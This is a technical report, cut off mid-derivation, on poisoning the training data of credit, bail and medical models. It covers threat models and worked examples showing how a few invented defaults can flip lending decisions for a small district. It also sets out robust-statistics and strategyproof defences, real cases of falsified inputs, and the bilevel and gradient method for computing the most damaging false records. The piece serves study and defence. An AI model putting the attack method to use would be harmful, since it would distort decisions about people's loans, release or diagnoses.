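# Poisoned and tampered training data in credit, bail and medical models: attacks, detection and defences

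## How decision models learn from data, and who can change that data

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, changing or removal of training records to change what a model learns. It can affect any system whose owner relies on other people's data. This report covers models that estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether an arrested person will return to court if released before trial, and whether a scan shows disease. Lenders, judges and doctors act on these estimates. The training records come from other lenders, police forces, court clerks, hospitals and labelling contractors, and some of these contributors would benefit from a wrong estimate.

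Research on data poisoning began in computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers later applied the idea to medical images and to tables of health and financial data.

### From records to a decision

A training set is a list of records, each of which pairs features, the facts available when the decision was made, with a label, the outcome known afterwards. For a loan, the features might be income, existing debt and past late payments, and the label is whether the borrower defaulted. Here $x_i$ denotes the features of record $i$ and $y_i$ denotes its label, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The model is a formula with adjustable weights $\theta$ that turns features into an estimated probability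 $p$ of default. Logistic regression, the standard choice in credit scoring, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A neural network for analysing medical scans has millions of weights, but developers fit it in much the same way.

Fitting means searching for the weights with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is on one record. The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is $-\ln p$ if the default happened and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not. A forecast of 10% therefore costs 0.11 when the borrower repays and 2.30 when the borrower defaults. Over $n$ records, training solves

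$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is the average loss. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from relying heavily on a feature that only a few records support. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Every record has the same weight in that sum, $1/n$, whether it is true or false. Suppose the model can use a single feature to distinguish a group of $m$ loans, $k$ of which defaulted, from the rest. If it forecasts a default probability $p$ for the group, the group's average loss, ignoring the penalty, is $-\tfrac{k}{m}\ln p-(1-\tfrac{k}{m})\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=k/m$, the group's own default rate. Anyone who can change $k$ or $m$ can therefore change the forecast for the whole group.

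A threshold then turns the probability into a decision. Suppose a lender earns $1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default. Lending pays when the probability of default, $p$, is below 20%, because $1{,}500(1-p)$ then exceeds $6{,}000p$.

Bail tools often replace the formula with a points table that staff can fill in by hand. The best documented is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which four US states had adopted statewide by 2019. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), its developers fitted logistic regressions and rounded the results into points. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, a test of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) list the points for the risk of missing court: one for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and two for a single missed court date in the past two years. A defendant with all three has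 four points, which falls in group four of six. The county combines that group with a second one for the risk of rearrest to get a recommended level of monitoring. Judges there do not use the score to decide on detention.

### Who supplies the records

**Credit.** Three US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on more than 200 million consumers. Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025) lists lenders and debt collectors among the firms that supply data for those files. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Quarterly Consumer Credit Trends* (2020) calls the account histories "crucial inputs" to credit scoring models. A lender can supply both the features in a record (this year's balances) and its label (next year's missed payments).

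The same lender may also compete with the firms that read its data. Companies that use credit reports may also supply data for them, but supplying is voluntary and nobody has to report to every bureau, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023). The CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data* reports that large card issuers stopped sending the amounts their customers paid each month. The share of card accounts carrying that figure fell from 88% in late 2013 to 40% by 2015. The issuers' replies suggested that they wanted to make it harder for rivals to offer better terms to their most profitable customers. The issuers withheld true data, and the CFPB does not report that they falsified any. But the same motive could lead a lender to report false data, because a good customer who looks risky to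 every other lender would find it harder to leave. A debt collector could also gain from false data, because a false debt on a credit file puts pressure on the person to pay. Fraudsters could gain from invented histories of prompt repayment that make a certain kind of borrower look safe. Documented cases of contributors who reported falsely for gain go back to the 1960s.

Some credit models take in new data much more often than others. VantageScore, a company that sells a general-purpose credit score, launched version 4.0 in April 2017 and was publishing annual tests of that version two years later. Upstart, an online lending company, updates its model throughout the year. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 reports more than 100 million repayment events in its training data and describes a new model, released at the end of that year, whose training set also covers past applicants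 who borrowed elsewhere. The company says the gain in accuracy was over 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won, which is a strong commercial reason to train on outcomes at other firms.

Frequent retraining also gives a patient attacker repeated chances to tamper with the data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment in which researchers added a few malicious records to each round of retraining. The misclassification rate was 0.73% after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial points in two dimensions, so the results are weak evidence about a real loan book, but the slow start followed by a jump suggests that someone monitoring only the overall error rate could notice such an attack too late.

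**Bail.** The PSA's developers drew on nine datasets, seven from states and two from the federal pretrial system. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists 1,515,051 cases in total, of which the developers used 746,525. They kept only defendants who had been free at some point before trial, because a person in jail has no chance to miss court. Police supply the current charge, and courts supply past convictions and sentences. The same institutions produce the labels. Courts issue the warrant that marks a missed hearing, and police make the arrest that marks a new crime. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson got the jail bookings from the sheriff's office, the warrants from the circuit court, and the scores from the county's community justice department.

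Police can change the second label without recording anything false. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the project that helps courts adopt the tool, counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest, but Lovins and Magnuson count only jail bookings. Under the county's bookings-only definition, an officer who books a released defendant instead of issuing a citation creates a failure on pretrial release. A police force that opposed pretrial release could use this to make released defendants look more dangerous. A pretrial agency judged on its appearance rates would benefit if missed hearings went unrecorded. These incentives are inferred from who controls which entry and are not findings about any agency.

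The PSA's points are based on cases from 2001 to 2011. Its developers finished it in 2013, and Multnomah County adopted it ten years later. A false arrest record entered today cannot change those points, but it can raise one defendant's score and could end up in the data for a future revision. Recent records can affect other tools more. In March 2026, New York City's pretrial agency, the CJA, updated the court-appearance data behind its assessment (CJA, *Updating the Data*, 2026).

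Hospitals supply the scans used to train medical imaging models. The labels may come from the radiologist's original report, a later biopsy, or paid annotators working for the developer or an outside vendor. An annotator paid per image earns more by guessing quickly. A hospital that is paid more for sicker patients has a reason to record more disease than it finds, and a company that sells a treatment would profit from a model that overdiagnoses the condition it treats.

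Medical AI devices are rarely retrained, mostly because of the regulatory burden. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and says that later changes generally require a new submission. A manufacturer can avoid this by having the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. European manufacturers also often sell a fixed model, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* attributes to the paperwork and cost of reassessment. One exception is Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung disease, which its makers retrained under an approved plan. According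 to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the plan required the update to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its results in subgroups to be compared with those of the previous version.

A fixed model gives an attacker few openings after it reaches the market. It also keeps whatever poison got in beforehand, possibly for years.

### Poisoning and other kinds of bad data

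An applicant who overstates their income on a loan form is trying to fool a finished model. NIST classes altering inputs at decision time as evasion. The model's weights don't change, and the lie affects one decision. Poisoning changes the weights, so it affects people who have no connection with the false record. A false entry for a missed court date immediately adds two points to the defendant's own PSA score, but it changes other people's scores only if somebody later fits a model to it.

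A false income on a loan application can also corrupt training data. If the lender grants the loan, the false income enters the next training set alongside the real outcome, and enough such lies will weaken the link between stated income and repayment. Few of those applicants meant to change the model, which is why the definition of poisoning includes the intent to do so.

Purpose also separates poisoning from honest error and historical bias. The Stanford factsheet warns of sample bias and measurement error in the PSA's data, which came from nearly 300 jurisdictions. Heavier policing of one neighbourhood produces more arrests there even if people behave the same everywhere. Such flaws can do as much harm as an attack, and the training formula treats both the same way, but they need different defences. Random typing errors partly cancel out in a large average, and an auditor can study the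 habits of a police force. Attackers choose records for their effect on the model and can change tactics once they know the defence.

Model tampering changes the training procedure or the finished model rather than the training records. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a typical case in which a company without enough computing power sends its data to an outside firm, gets a model back and checks its accuracy on data the firm never saw. To pass this check, a dishonest firm only has to keep the model accurate. Joint training between banks is harder to classify. Each bank trains on its own customers' data and sends only its proposed weight changes to a central server, which, as Zeng and colleagues point out, cannot inspect the records behind them. NIST counts a malicious update of this kind as an attack on the model, even though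 its sender also contributes data.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on everyone. A saboteur or a competitor might want that, but NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects the damage. A targeted attack changes decisions about chosen people or a chosen group and leaves other decisions unchanged. Most of the motives above suggest targeted attacks. For example, a lender protecting its best customers would not benefit from a model that makes more errors on everyone.

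An attacker's knowledge of the data and the model ranges from complete (a white-box attack) to none (a black-box attack). Even without this knowledge, an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against it. Cina and colleagues cite work showing that such poison often works on the real target too.

Capability means which fields an attacker can change, and in how many records. A lender may control both features and labels, while a hired annotator controls only labels. A hospital that sends scans to outside annotators controls only the images, and researchers call an attack under that restriction "clean-label". Capability is also separate from knowledge. The PSA's factors and weights are public, so an attacker could know everything about it and still have no way to change its training set, which closed more than a decade ago. If a lender keeps its formula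 secret but retrains all year on other firms' records, an attacker at one of those firms could alter the training data without knowing the formula.

The simplest technique is label flipping, which changes the outcome on a genuine record, for instance from repaid to defaulted. NIST says that ruining a whole model this way may require changing a large share of the data. In a test that Zeng and colleagues describe, flipping only 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. This is probably compatible with NIST's statement, because fraud is rare and a small fraction of all labels can be a large fraction of the labels that mark fraud.

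An attacker can also inject records of invented borrowers or patients, which requires no access to anybody else's entries. A backdoor takes more preparation. The attacker puts a pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan, on some training records that carry the label they want, and later adds the same mark to any scan whose result they want to control. The model performs normally on unmarked scans.

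### Ten invented defaults

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 loans, 1,000 ended in default, a rate of 10%. Forty of the loans come from one district, and four of those defaulted, also 10%. A contributor then adds loan records for ten invented borrowers from the district, all marked as defaults.

The district's default rate rises from 4 in 40 (10%) to 14 in 50 (28%), while the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.09%. The poisoning rate is 0.1% of the clean training set, but the ten records make up a fifth of the model's data on the district. If the lender uses the 20% threshold from the earlier example, and its model gives the district its own weight without any penalty, it now refuses a typical applicant there whom it would previously have approved. Six invented defaults would have been enough to change that decision.

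Regularisation raises the price. Let $w$ be the district's weight, meaning the shift it adds to the log-odds of default, and hold the rest of the model at 10%. The best weight then satisfies

$$m\,p(w)+n\lambda w=k,\qquad p(w)=\frac{1}{1+9e^{-w}}$$

With $m=50$, $k=14$, $n=10{,}010$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the solution is $w\approx0.575$, which gives a forecast of 16.5% instead of 28%. The district stays under the threshold, and the attacker needs 16 invented defaults to push it over, which is still only 0.16% of the clean data. But if 14 of 50 real borrowers in the district had defaulted, the model would give the same 16.5% forecast, and the lender would underestimate a real risk.

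The successful attack barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose the lender used to approve all 40 real borrowers in the district, which was the right decision for 36 of them, and now refuses them all, which is right for only 4. Over 10,000 loans, accuracy falls by 0.32 percentage points. A test on 1,000 loans would include about four from the district, and chance alone moves a 90% accuracy figure by about one point between samples of that size. Small groups are easy to attack because they have few records, and for the same reason they have little effect on the average accuracy that most tests report. Since 2020, experiments on bail and credit data have demonstrated working attacks on groups that exploit this.

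Checking the district separately will not show whether the model is right to refuse loans there if the lender uses the same poisoned file. On the 40 real loans, approving everyone earns $54,000 from the borrowers who repay and loses $24,000 on the four who default, a profit of $30,000. With the ten invented defaults included, the same policy appears to lose $30,000, so an analyst who trusted the file would conclude that the model was right to refuse.

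## Contributors who gain from false reports, since the 1960s

The ten invented defaults worked because a default rate is an average, and every record moves an average. Statisticians began to study that weakness systematically in the 1960s, when they worried more about faulty measurements than dishonest ones. The usual starting point is still Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964. Most observations come from the distribution that the statistician expects, and a share $\eta$ comes from some other distribution about which the statistician knows nothing:

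$$F=(1-\eta)\,\Phi+\eta H$$

Here $\Phi$ is a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and $H$ is the contamination. The poisoning rate $\eta$ is the share of all records that are poisoned.

If all the contamination sits at a single value $z$, the mean of $F$ is $\eta z$, so whoever chooses $z$ can put the mean anywhere, even with only 1% of the records. The median moves furthest when all the false values lie above it, and it then settles at the point $t$ where $(1-\eta)\Phi(t)=\tfrac12$, however far out those values lie. This point is 0.013 standard deviations from the true centre for 1% contamination, 0.14 for 10% and 0.97 for 40%.

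The median has a cost. On clean bell-curve data it needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber proposed a compromise, in which $t$ now stands for the gap between a record and the estimate:

$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 t^2 & \text{if } |t|<c\\[2pt] c|t|-\tfrac12c^2 & \text{if } |t|\ge c\end{cases}$$

The slope of this loss measures how strongly one record pulls on the estimate. Under squared loss, the pull keeps growing with the record's distance from the estimate, but under this loss it stops growing at distance $c$. A very large $c$ gives the mean, and a $c$ close to zero gives the median. Huber proved that the right $c$ gives the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, provided the contamination is symmetric around the true centre. A contributor with a motive pushes the estimate in one direction, so the proof offers less assurance against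 poisoning than against faulty instruments. Methods developed since 2018 go further and drop the records with the largest losses.

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit Frank Hampel's 1968 work with a simpler measure, the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of records that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ records and one half for the median. No estimator that shifts along with its data can have a higher breakdown point than the median. For example, if a data set contains 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 and the same three values with a million added to each, nobody can tell from the values alone which half is genuine.

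The breakdown point suits quantities with no natural limits. A default rate cannot pass 100% however many records an attacker invents, so in the formal sense the estimate never breaks down. Davies and Gather find that the weights in a regularised form of logistic regression stay finite for typical data unless an attacker replaces nearly every record. With 20 features and 10,000 records, the breakdown point is 99.8%. An attacker who replaced most of those records could reverse the model's decisions while its weights stayed finite, so the figure offers a lender little reassurance.

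### How many malicious errors a learner can tolerate

For a yes-or-no decision, a more useful measure is the share of cases that the model gets wrong. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, used it to set a limit on every possible learning method. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it with probability $\eta$. The adversary knows the true rule, sees the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. If the learner must misjudge fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the positive cases, and fewer than $\varepsilon$ of the negative ones, it can succeed on every population only if

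$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the error rate must stay below 9.1%.

The proof uses two situations that produce identical data. In a lending example, suppose that everyone in district A defaults, everyone in district B repays, and A accounts for 10% of all genuine defaults. The adversary supplies one in eleven of the default records, all of them false reports from B. Genuine defaults from A make up 10% of the remaining ten elevenths, which is also one in eleven of the total. Now suppose the districts swap roles and the adversary invents defaults from A at the same rate. The lender again sees one default in eleven from A, one in eleven from B and the rest from elsewhere. The adversary can make the records of repaid loans match in the same way. Whatever the lender decides about the two districts, in at least one of the situations it misjudges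 a tenth of the defaulters or a tenth of the good borrowers.

More data cannot help, because the two sources are identical. An attacker needs fewer false records when the group is smaller, because they only have to match the number of the group's genuine records. If A accounted for only 1% of defaults, false records at a rate just under 1% would be enough.

Accidental errors are far less harmful than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can reach high accuracy when chance flips the labels at any rate below one half. Random flips affect both districts alike, so a model with enough records can still learn the true pattern. With an adversary, the model's error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

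Kearns and Li also proved that if the error rate is below $\varepsilon/4$, any rule that comes close to minimising its disagreements with a large enough sample is accurate enough, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. The learner needs much more data as the error rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the minimum is on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ is the distance below the limit and $d$ measures how flexible the rule is (21 for a linear rule with 20 features). Ignoring constant factors, 90% accuracy with that linear rule requires about 3,100 examples when the error rate is one percentage point below the limit, and about 121,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

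A learner that sees only one kind of outcome tolerates a smaller share of false examples. Kearns and Li show that for rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", chosen from $n$ yes-or-no features, training on positive cases alone lowers the limit to $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error rate. With 21 features and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.5%, which is a problem for a fraud model that learns only from confirmed frauds.

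None of these figures is a safety margin for a real credit model. The theory assumes that some rule in the class classifies everyone correctly, but no rule does this for real borrowers. The limit also describes the least favourable population, and an attacker can't choose the population.

### Contributors who want a model that suits them

A hospital or lender that submits false data often wants the model to work, but in its own favour, whereas a saboteur wants it to fail. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, call the resulting errors strategic noise and argue that treating every false report as sabotage is often too pessimistic. If a developer can design the training so that each contributor does best by reporting honestly, it has no false records to filter out.

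Suppose five hospitals are setting a common threshold on a risk scale for starting a treatment, and they prefer 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The mean is 14. The hospital that prefers 18 can work out that the other four reports add up to 52, so it can raise the mean to 18 by reporting 38, which brings the total to 90. If the developer takes the median instead, reporting 38 changes nothing, because the middle value is still 14. The hospital can move the median only by reporting less than 14, which lowers it. An alliance with the hospital that prefers 16 would not help, because raising the median requires a hospital that prefers 14 or less to report more than 14, and this would move the threshold further from the one that hospital prefers.

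Huber's compromise falls in between. With $c=10$, honest reports give 14, and any report of 25.5 or more from the last hospital raises the result to 15.5. That hospital can still gain by lying, but not as much.

The mean gets worse when every hospital lies. If the developer accepts reports from 0 to 40, the hospitals that prefer 10, 12 and 14 can settle on reporting 0 while those that prefer 16 and 18 report 40. The mean is then 16, and no hospital can do better by changing only its own report. The result also depends on the permitted range. If the developer accepts reports up to 100, the hospital that prefers 18 can get that result by reporting 90 while the other four report 0.

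A method is strategyproof if no contributor can ever gain by lying, whatever the others report, and group strategyproof if no coalition can gain without making at least one of its members worse off. Chen and colleagues trace the median's version of this property to work on voting from 1961. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, extended it from a single number to whole models. In their basic setting each contributor has one record. Everyone can see its features, but only the contributor knows the true label, and the contributor wants the model's prediction for that record to be as close to the label as possible. The developer fits the model by minimising the absolute loss,

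$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert y_i-f(x_i)\rvert$$

and breaks ties by choosing the smallest function. Dekel and colleagues proved that this procedure is group strategyproof whenever the permitted models form a convex class, meaning that a blend of any two permitted models is also permitted. Linear models qualify.

The reason is the same as for the hospitals. A record above the fitted line pulls the line up with the same force whether it is one unit above or a hundred, so a contributor whose true value is already above the line gains nothing by reporting a higher one. It could change the pull only by reporting a value on or below the line, and if the line then moved, it would move away from the contributor's true value.

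Squared loss, the usual choice for regression, does not offer this protection. Dekel and colleagues showed that for any loss whose slope rises without limit, some datasets let a contributor gain by lying, unless the model is flexible enough to fit every possible set of labels perfectly. Losses that discount distant records more heavily than absolute loss does can also reward lying. For example, if the loss is the square root of the gap between the fitted and reported values, contributors with values 1, 2, 4 and 6 get a fitted constant of 2. The contributor with 6 can report 4 instead, which raises the constant to 4, closer to their true value.

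Chen and colleagues showed that a developer can weight the records differently and add a convex penalty, such as the usual regularisation term, without losing the guarantee. They also found a second family of group strategyproof methods. These methods divide the contributors into groups by their features and fit a surface that passes through a record of a chosen rank in each group. But small changes can destroy the property. Quantile regression, which weights errors above and below the line differently, is strategyproof when it estimates a single number but can lose that property when the model has features.

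Removing the incentive to lie can also reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee a squared error below twice that of ordinary least squares on every data set of four or more records. For absolute loss, they guarantee only $n$ times the least-squares error, which is too weak to be useful for a large loan book. They left open whether another strategyproof method does better.

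### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies only when each contributor supplies a single record, but a lender supplies thousands. Dekel and colleagues give a small example with two contributors and a model that must predict the same value for everybody. The first contributor holds the labels 1, 1 and 0, and the second holds 0, 0 and 1. The labels are tied at three each, and the rule breaks ties in favour of 0, so the model is wrong on two of the first contributor's three records. If that contributor reports its 0 as a 1, there are four ones and two zeros, so the model predicts 1 and is wrong on only one of the contributor's true labels.

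Dekel and colleagues proposed fitting a separate model to each contributor's records, replacing that contributor's labels with the model's predictions, and then fitting the final model to the relabelled data. In the example, the first contributor's labels become 1, 1, 1 whether it lies or not. The repair works for a constant prediction, or for a line through the origin with one feature. In those cases the total error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a lower multiple. The repair fails for a straight line with both a slope and an intercept. Credit models have dozens of features, and for models with two or more, Dekel and colleagues conjectured that the only strategyproof method able to produce every possible model is a dictatorship, in which one contributor's data decide everything.

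Payments can give contributors a reason to report truthfully, whatever loss function measures the model's error. The developer charges each contributor the total error that the final model makes on everyone else's records. The contributor's bill plus the model's error on its own records then equals the total error, so the contributor does best when the model minimises that total, which the model does when the contributor reports truthfully. Coalitions can still cheat by misreporting to lower each other's bills. A more basic obstacle in US credit reporting is that supplying data is voluntary, so a lender could respond to a bill by leaving.

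The theorem also assumes that nobody can falsify features. In *Incentive Compatible Estimators*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) study a person who must disclose personal characteristics to a statistician, who then uses a penalised regression to choose an action for that person. They ask whether the person does best by telling the truth. Lying may be better, because the penalty shrinks the regression's weights. If the right action is twice a characteristic and the penalty has shrunk the weight from 2 to 1.5, someone whose true value is 10 gets an action of 15 instead of 20, and could get 20 by claiming about 13.3.

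The assumption about motives matters most for credit and bail. Strategyproof training leads contributors to report the prediction they want. A hospital that reports its preferred threshold is being honest, but whether a borrower defaulted is a fact that doesn't depend on what the lender prefers. A lender that wants its best customers to look risky to rivals does best by marking them as defaults, under absolute loss as well as squared loss. The median would limit how much the lender gains by exaggerating, but the lender would still have a reason to report falsely.

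### Recorded cases

No public record up to December 2026 documents deliberate poisoning of the training data behind a deployed bail, credit or diagnostic model. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attack can succeed while barely changing overall accuracy, and one false entry looks much like an honest mistake. But the cases on record also suggest a simpler explanation: people who wanted a different decision usually had a quicker way to get it than waiting for a model to be retrained.

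The closest match to the theory comes from retail. The Spanish fashion chain Zara used regression to forecast each shop's weekly demand from past sales and its manager's requests. Managers' pay depended largely on their own shop's sales. According to Dekel and colleagues, researchers who described the system believed managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they expected a popular item to run short. To get more stock, the managers were inflating an input to the current decision.

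Loan officers have also manipulated the data they enter. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined nearly 250,000 retail loan applications. The officers were paid according to how much they lent. A model rated each applicant from hard information alone, so officers had no formal way to add their own opinion. They ran applications through the model repeatedly to get them over the cut-off. The pattern appeared around the cut-off, and again when the cut-off changed. Loans with more trials defaulted more often, which would be odd if the officers had only been correcting typing errors. The evidence of intent is statistical but fairly strong. Where officers can use their own judgement, those paid by volume have inflated their ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations.

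These officers altered decision inputs to get an applicant approved. Like an applicant's false income, the altered figures could still distort a model later trained on them. Suppose 1,000 honest borrowers with the same set of figures default at 5%. Officers edit another 100 applications to show those figures, but these borrowers default at 15%. The combined default rate is 5.9%, and a model trained on the combined group would overestimate the risk of every honest borrower in that group.

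Mortgage data became misleading before the 2008 financial crisis without anyone having to falsify them. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, who saw only certain characteristics of each loan. As lenders sold more loans, they had more reason to approve applicants who looked good on those characteristics, even if other information suggested they might not repay. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* says lenders stopped asking about job security and upcoming expenses, for example. A model fitted when lenders sold few loans later underpredicted defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the information investors didn't see mattered most.

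Lenders in this account changed which loans they made, which changed what a given set of figures meant, but nobody altered a training record or a decision rule. Rajan and colleagues show a motive to sell loans but no intent to mislead a model, so this was not poisoning, and a filter for false records would have missed it. Changed incentives may not fully explain the failure, since default models also failed in a period when private securitisation hardly existed.

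Police records include deliberate falsehoods. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined 13 US jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise unlawful policing. They concluded that data from this kind of policing went directly into Chicago's system. They could not judge whether the same happened in Maricopa County, Arizona, because too little information about the software there was public. They also cite retired New York commanders who said that pressure to show falling crime had led some colleagues to manipulate the statistics. Officers who falsified the records from which developers build models did so to meet a target or justify an arrest, and nobody has shown that they meant to influence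 the software. Bail tools also use arrest data from police forces, so the same falsehoods could reach them.

The case with the clearest proof of intent involved decision rules in medical software. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health record software, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence what doctors prescribed. The software showed doctors treatment alerts during appointments. According to the department, drug companies that paid for alerts helped choose the medical guidelines behind them and the criteria that triggered them, and sometimes drafted the wording. The scheme did not require falsifying patient records, so an audit of the patient data would not have uncovered it.

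## Finding the most damaging records, since 2008

Nobody has documented a poisoned credit, bail or diagnostic model in use, so researchers have measured what poisoning can do by attacking models of their own. The early attackers wrote their false records by hand. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in a user's spam and in legitimate mail. They made it useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. In *interesting paper*, a note to the filter's mailing list, Mason (2008) describes the method as loading spam with huge dictionaries, so that the filter blocks more genuine mail after training on them.

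Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and an ordinary word appears in two of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Adding 20 dictionary messages, 1% of the clean count, puts the word in 2% of spam, compared with 0.2% of legitimate mail. The word now looks like a sign of spam, and so do thousands of others. All 20 messages are correctly labelled as spam. Nelson and colleagues also used a targeted attack to stop victims from receiving particular messages.

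This works because an email can contain any number of words. A loan record has a fixed list of fields, each with a limited range, and the most harmful values are much less obvious. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, had a computer find them. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The researchers trained one on 100 handwritten digits of two kinds, such as 7s and 1s. They then added a single 7 labelled as a 1, and an algorithm adjusted its pixels to raise the error as much as possible. In their sample runs, that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a random mislabelled digit did. The changes straightened the bottom of the 7, making it look more like a 1. Results varied widely when they repeated the attack on other small training sets.

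### The bilevel problem

The attacker in that experiment was solving a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let $D$ be the genuine training records, $P$ the false ones, and $V$ a set of genuine records on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker solves

$$\max_{P}\;W(V,\hat\theta_P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat\theta_P=\arg\min_\theta L(D\cup P,\theta)$$

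Here $L$ is the developer's training objective, the average loss plus the penalty on large weights, and $W$ is the trained model's loss on $V$. The attacker chooses $P$ knowing that the developer will then train on all the data, including $P$. In an indiscriminate attack, $V$ is a sample of the whole population. In a targeted attack, $V$ includes only the people for whom the attacker wants to change the model's decisions.

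Testing one choice of $P$ requires training a model, and there are far too many choices to test them all. A hundred false records with 20 features each have 2,000 values to set.

A small example shows another difficulty. Fit a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, to 100 genuine records that all have $x=0.5$ and $y=0.25$. Least squares gives a slope of

$$\theta=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{12.5}{25}=0.5$$

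Five false records at $x=0.5$, $y=0$ add nothing to the top of the fraction and 1.25 to the bottom, so the slope falls to 0.476. If the same five records are at $x=1$ instead, they add 5 to the bottom, and the slope falls to 0.417. The attacker would need 20 false records at $x=0.5$ to do as much damage as five at $x=1$. A poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage without the positions of the false records.

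If $x$ and $y$ must both stay between 0 and 1, any small move away from $x=1$, $y=0$ weakens the attack, but five records at about $x=0.85$, $y=1$ move the slope slightly further from its true value, raising it to 0.585. Any path between the two positions crosses the original line, where records do no damage, so an algorithm that only moves towards greater damage stops at whichever peak is on its side of the line. Real problems can have many such peaks, so a computed attack shows that at least this much damage is possible, and a worse attack may exist.

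### The gradient through the trained model

To move towards greater damage, the attacker needs a gradient, which gives the change in $W$ when one false record $x_c$ moves slightly. The record affects $W$ only by changing the trained weights, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\frac{dW}{dx_c}=\left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta W$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta W$ is easy to calculate. The other part, the response of the trained weights to the record, seems to require retraining for every possible move. When the developer's problem is convex, meaning that its loss surface is bowl-shaped, there is a shortcut. At the trained weights the slope of $L$ is zero, since otherwise the developer could still improve the fit. After $x_c$ moves and the developer retrains, the slope must be zero again. The direct effect of the move on the slope and the effect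 of the change in the weights must therefore cancel out:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_c}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_c}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_c}$$

The matrix $\partial^2L/\partial\theta^2$, called the Hessian, measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their best values. If the loss rises steeply, a false record can't move the weights far. Regularisation makes it rise more steeply, which also explains why the attack on the district's borrowers became harder.

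For the line through the origin, the formula gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx_c}=-\frac{2\theta x_c-y_c}{\sum x_i^2}$$

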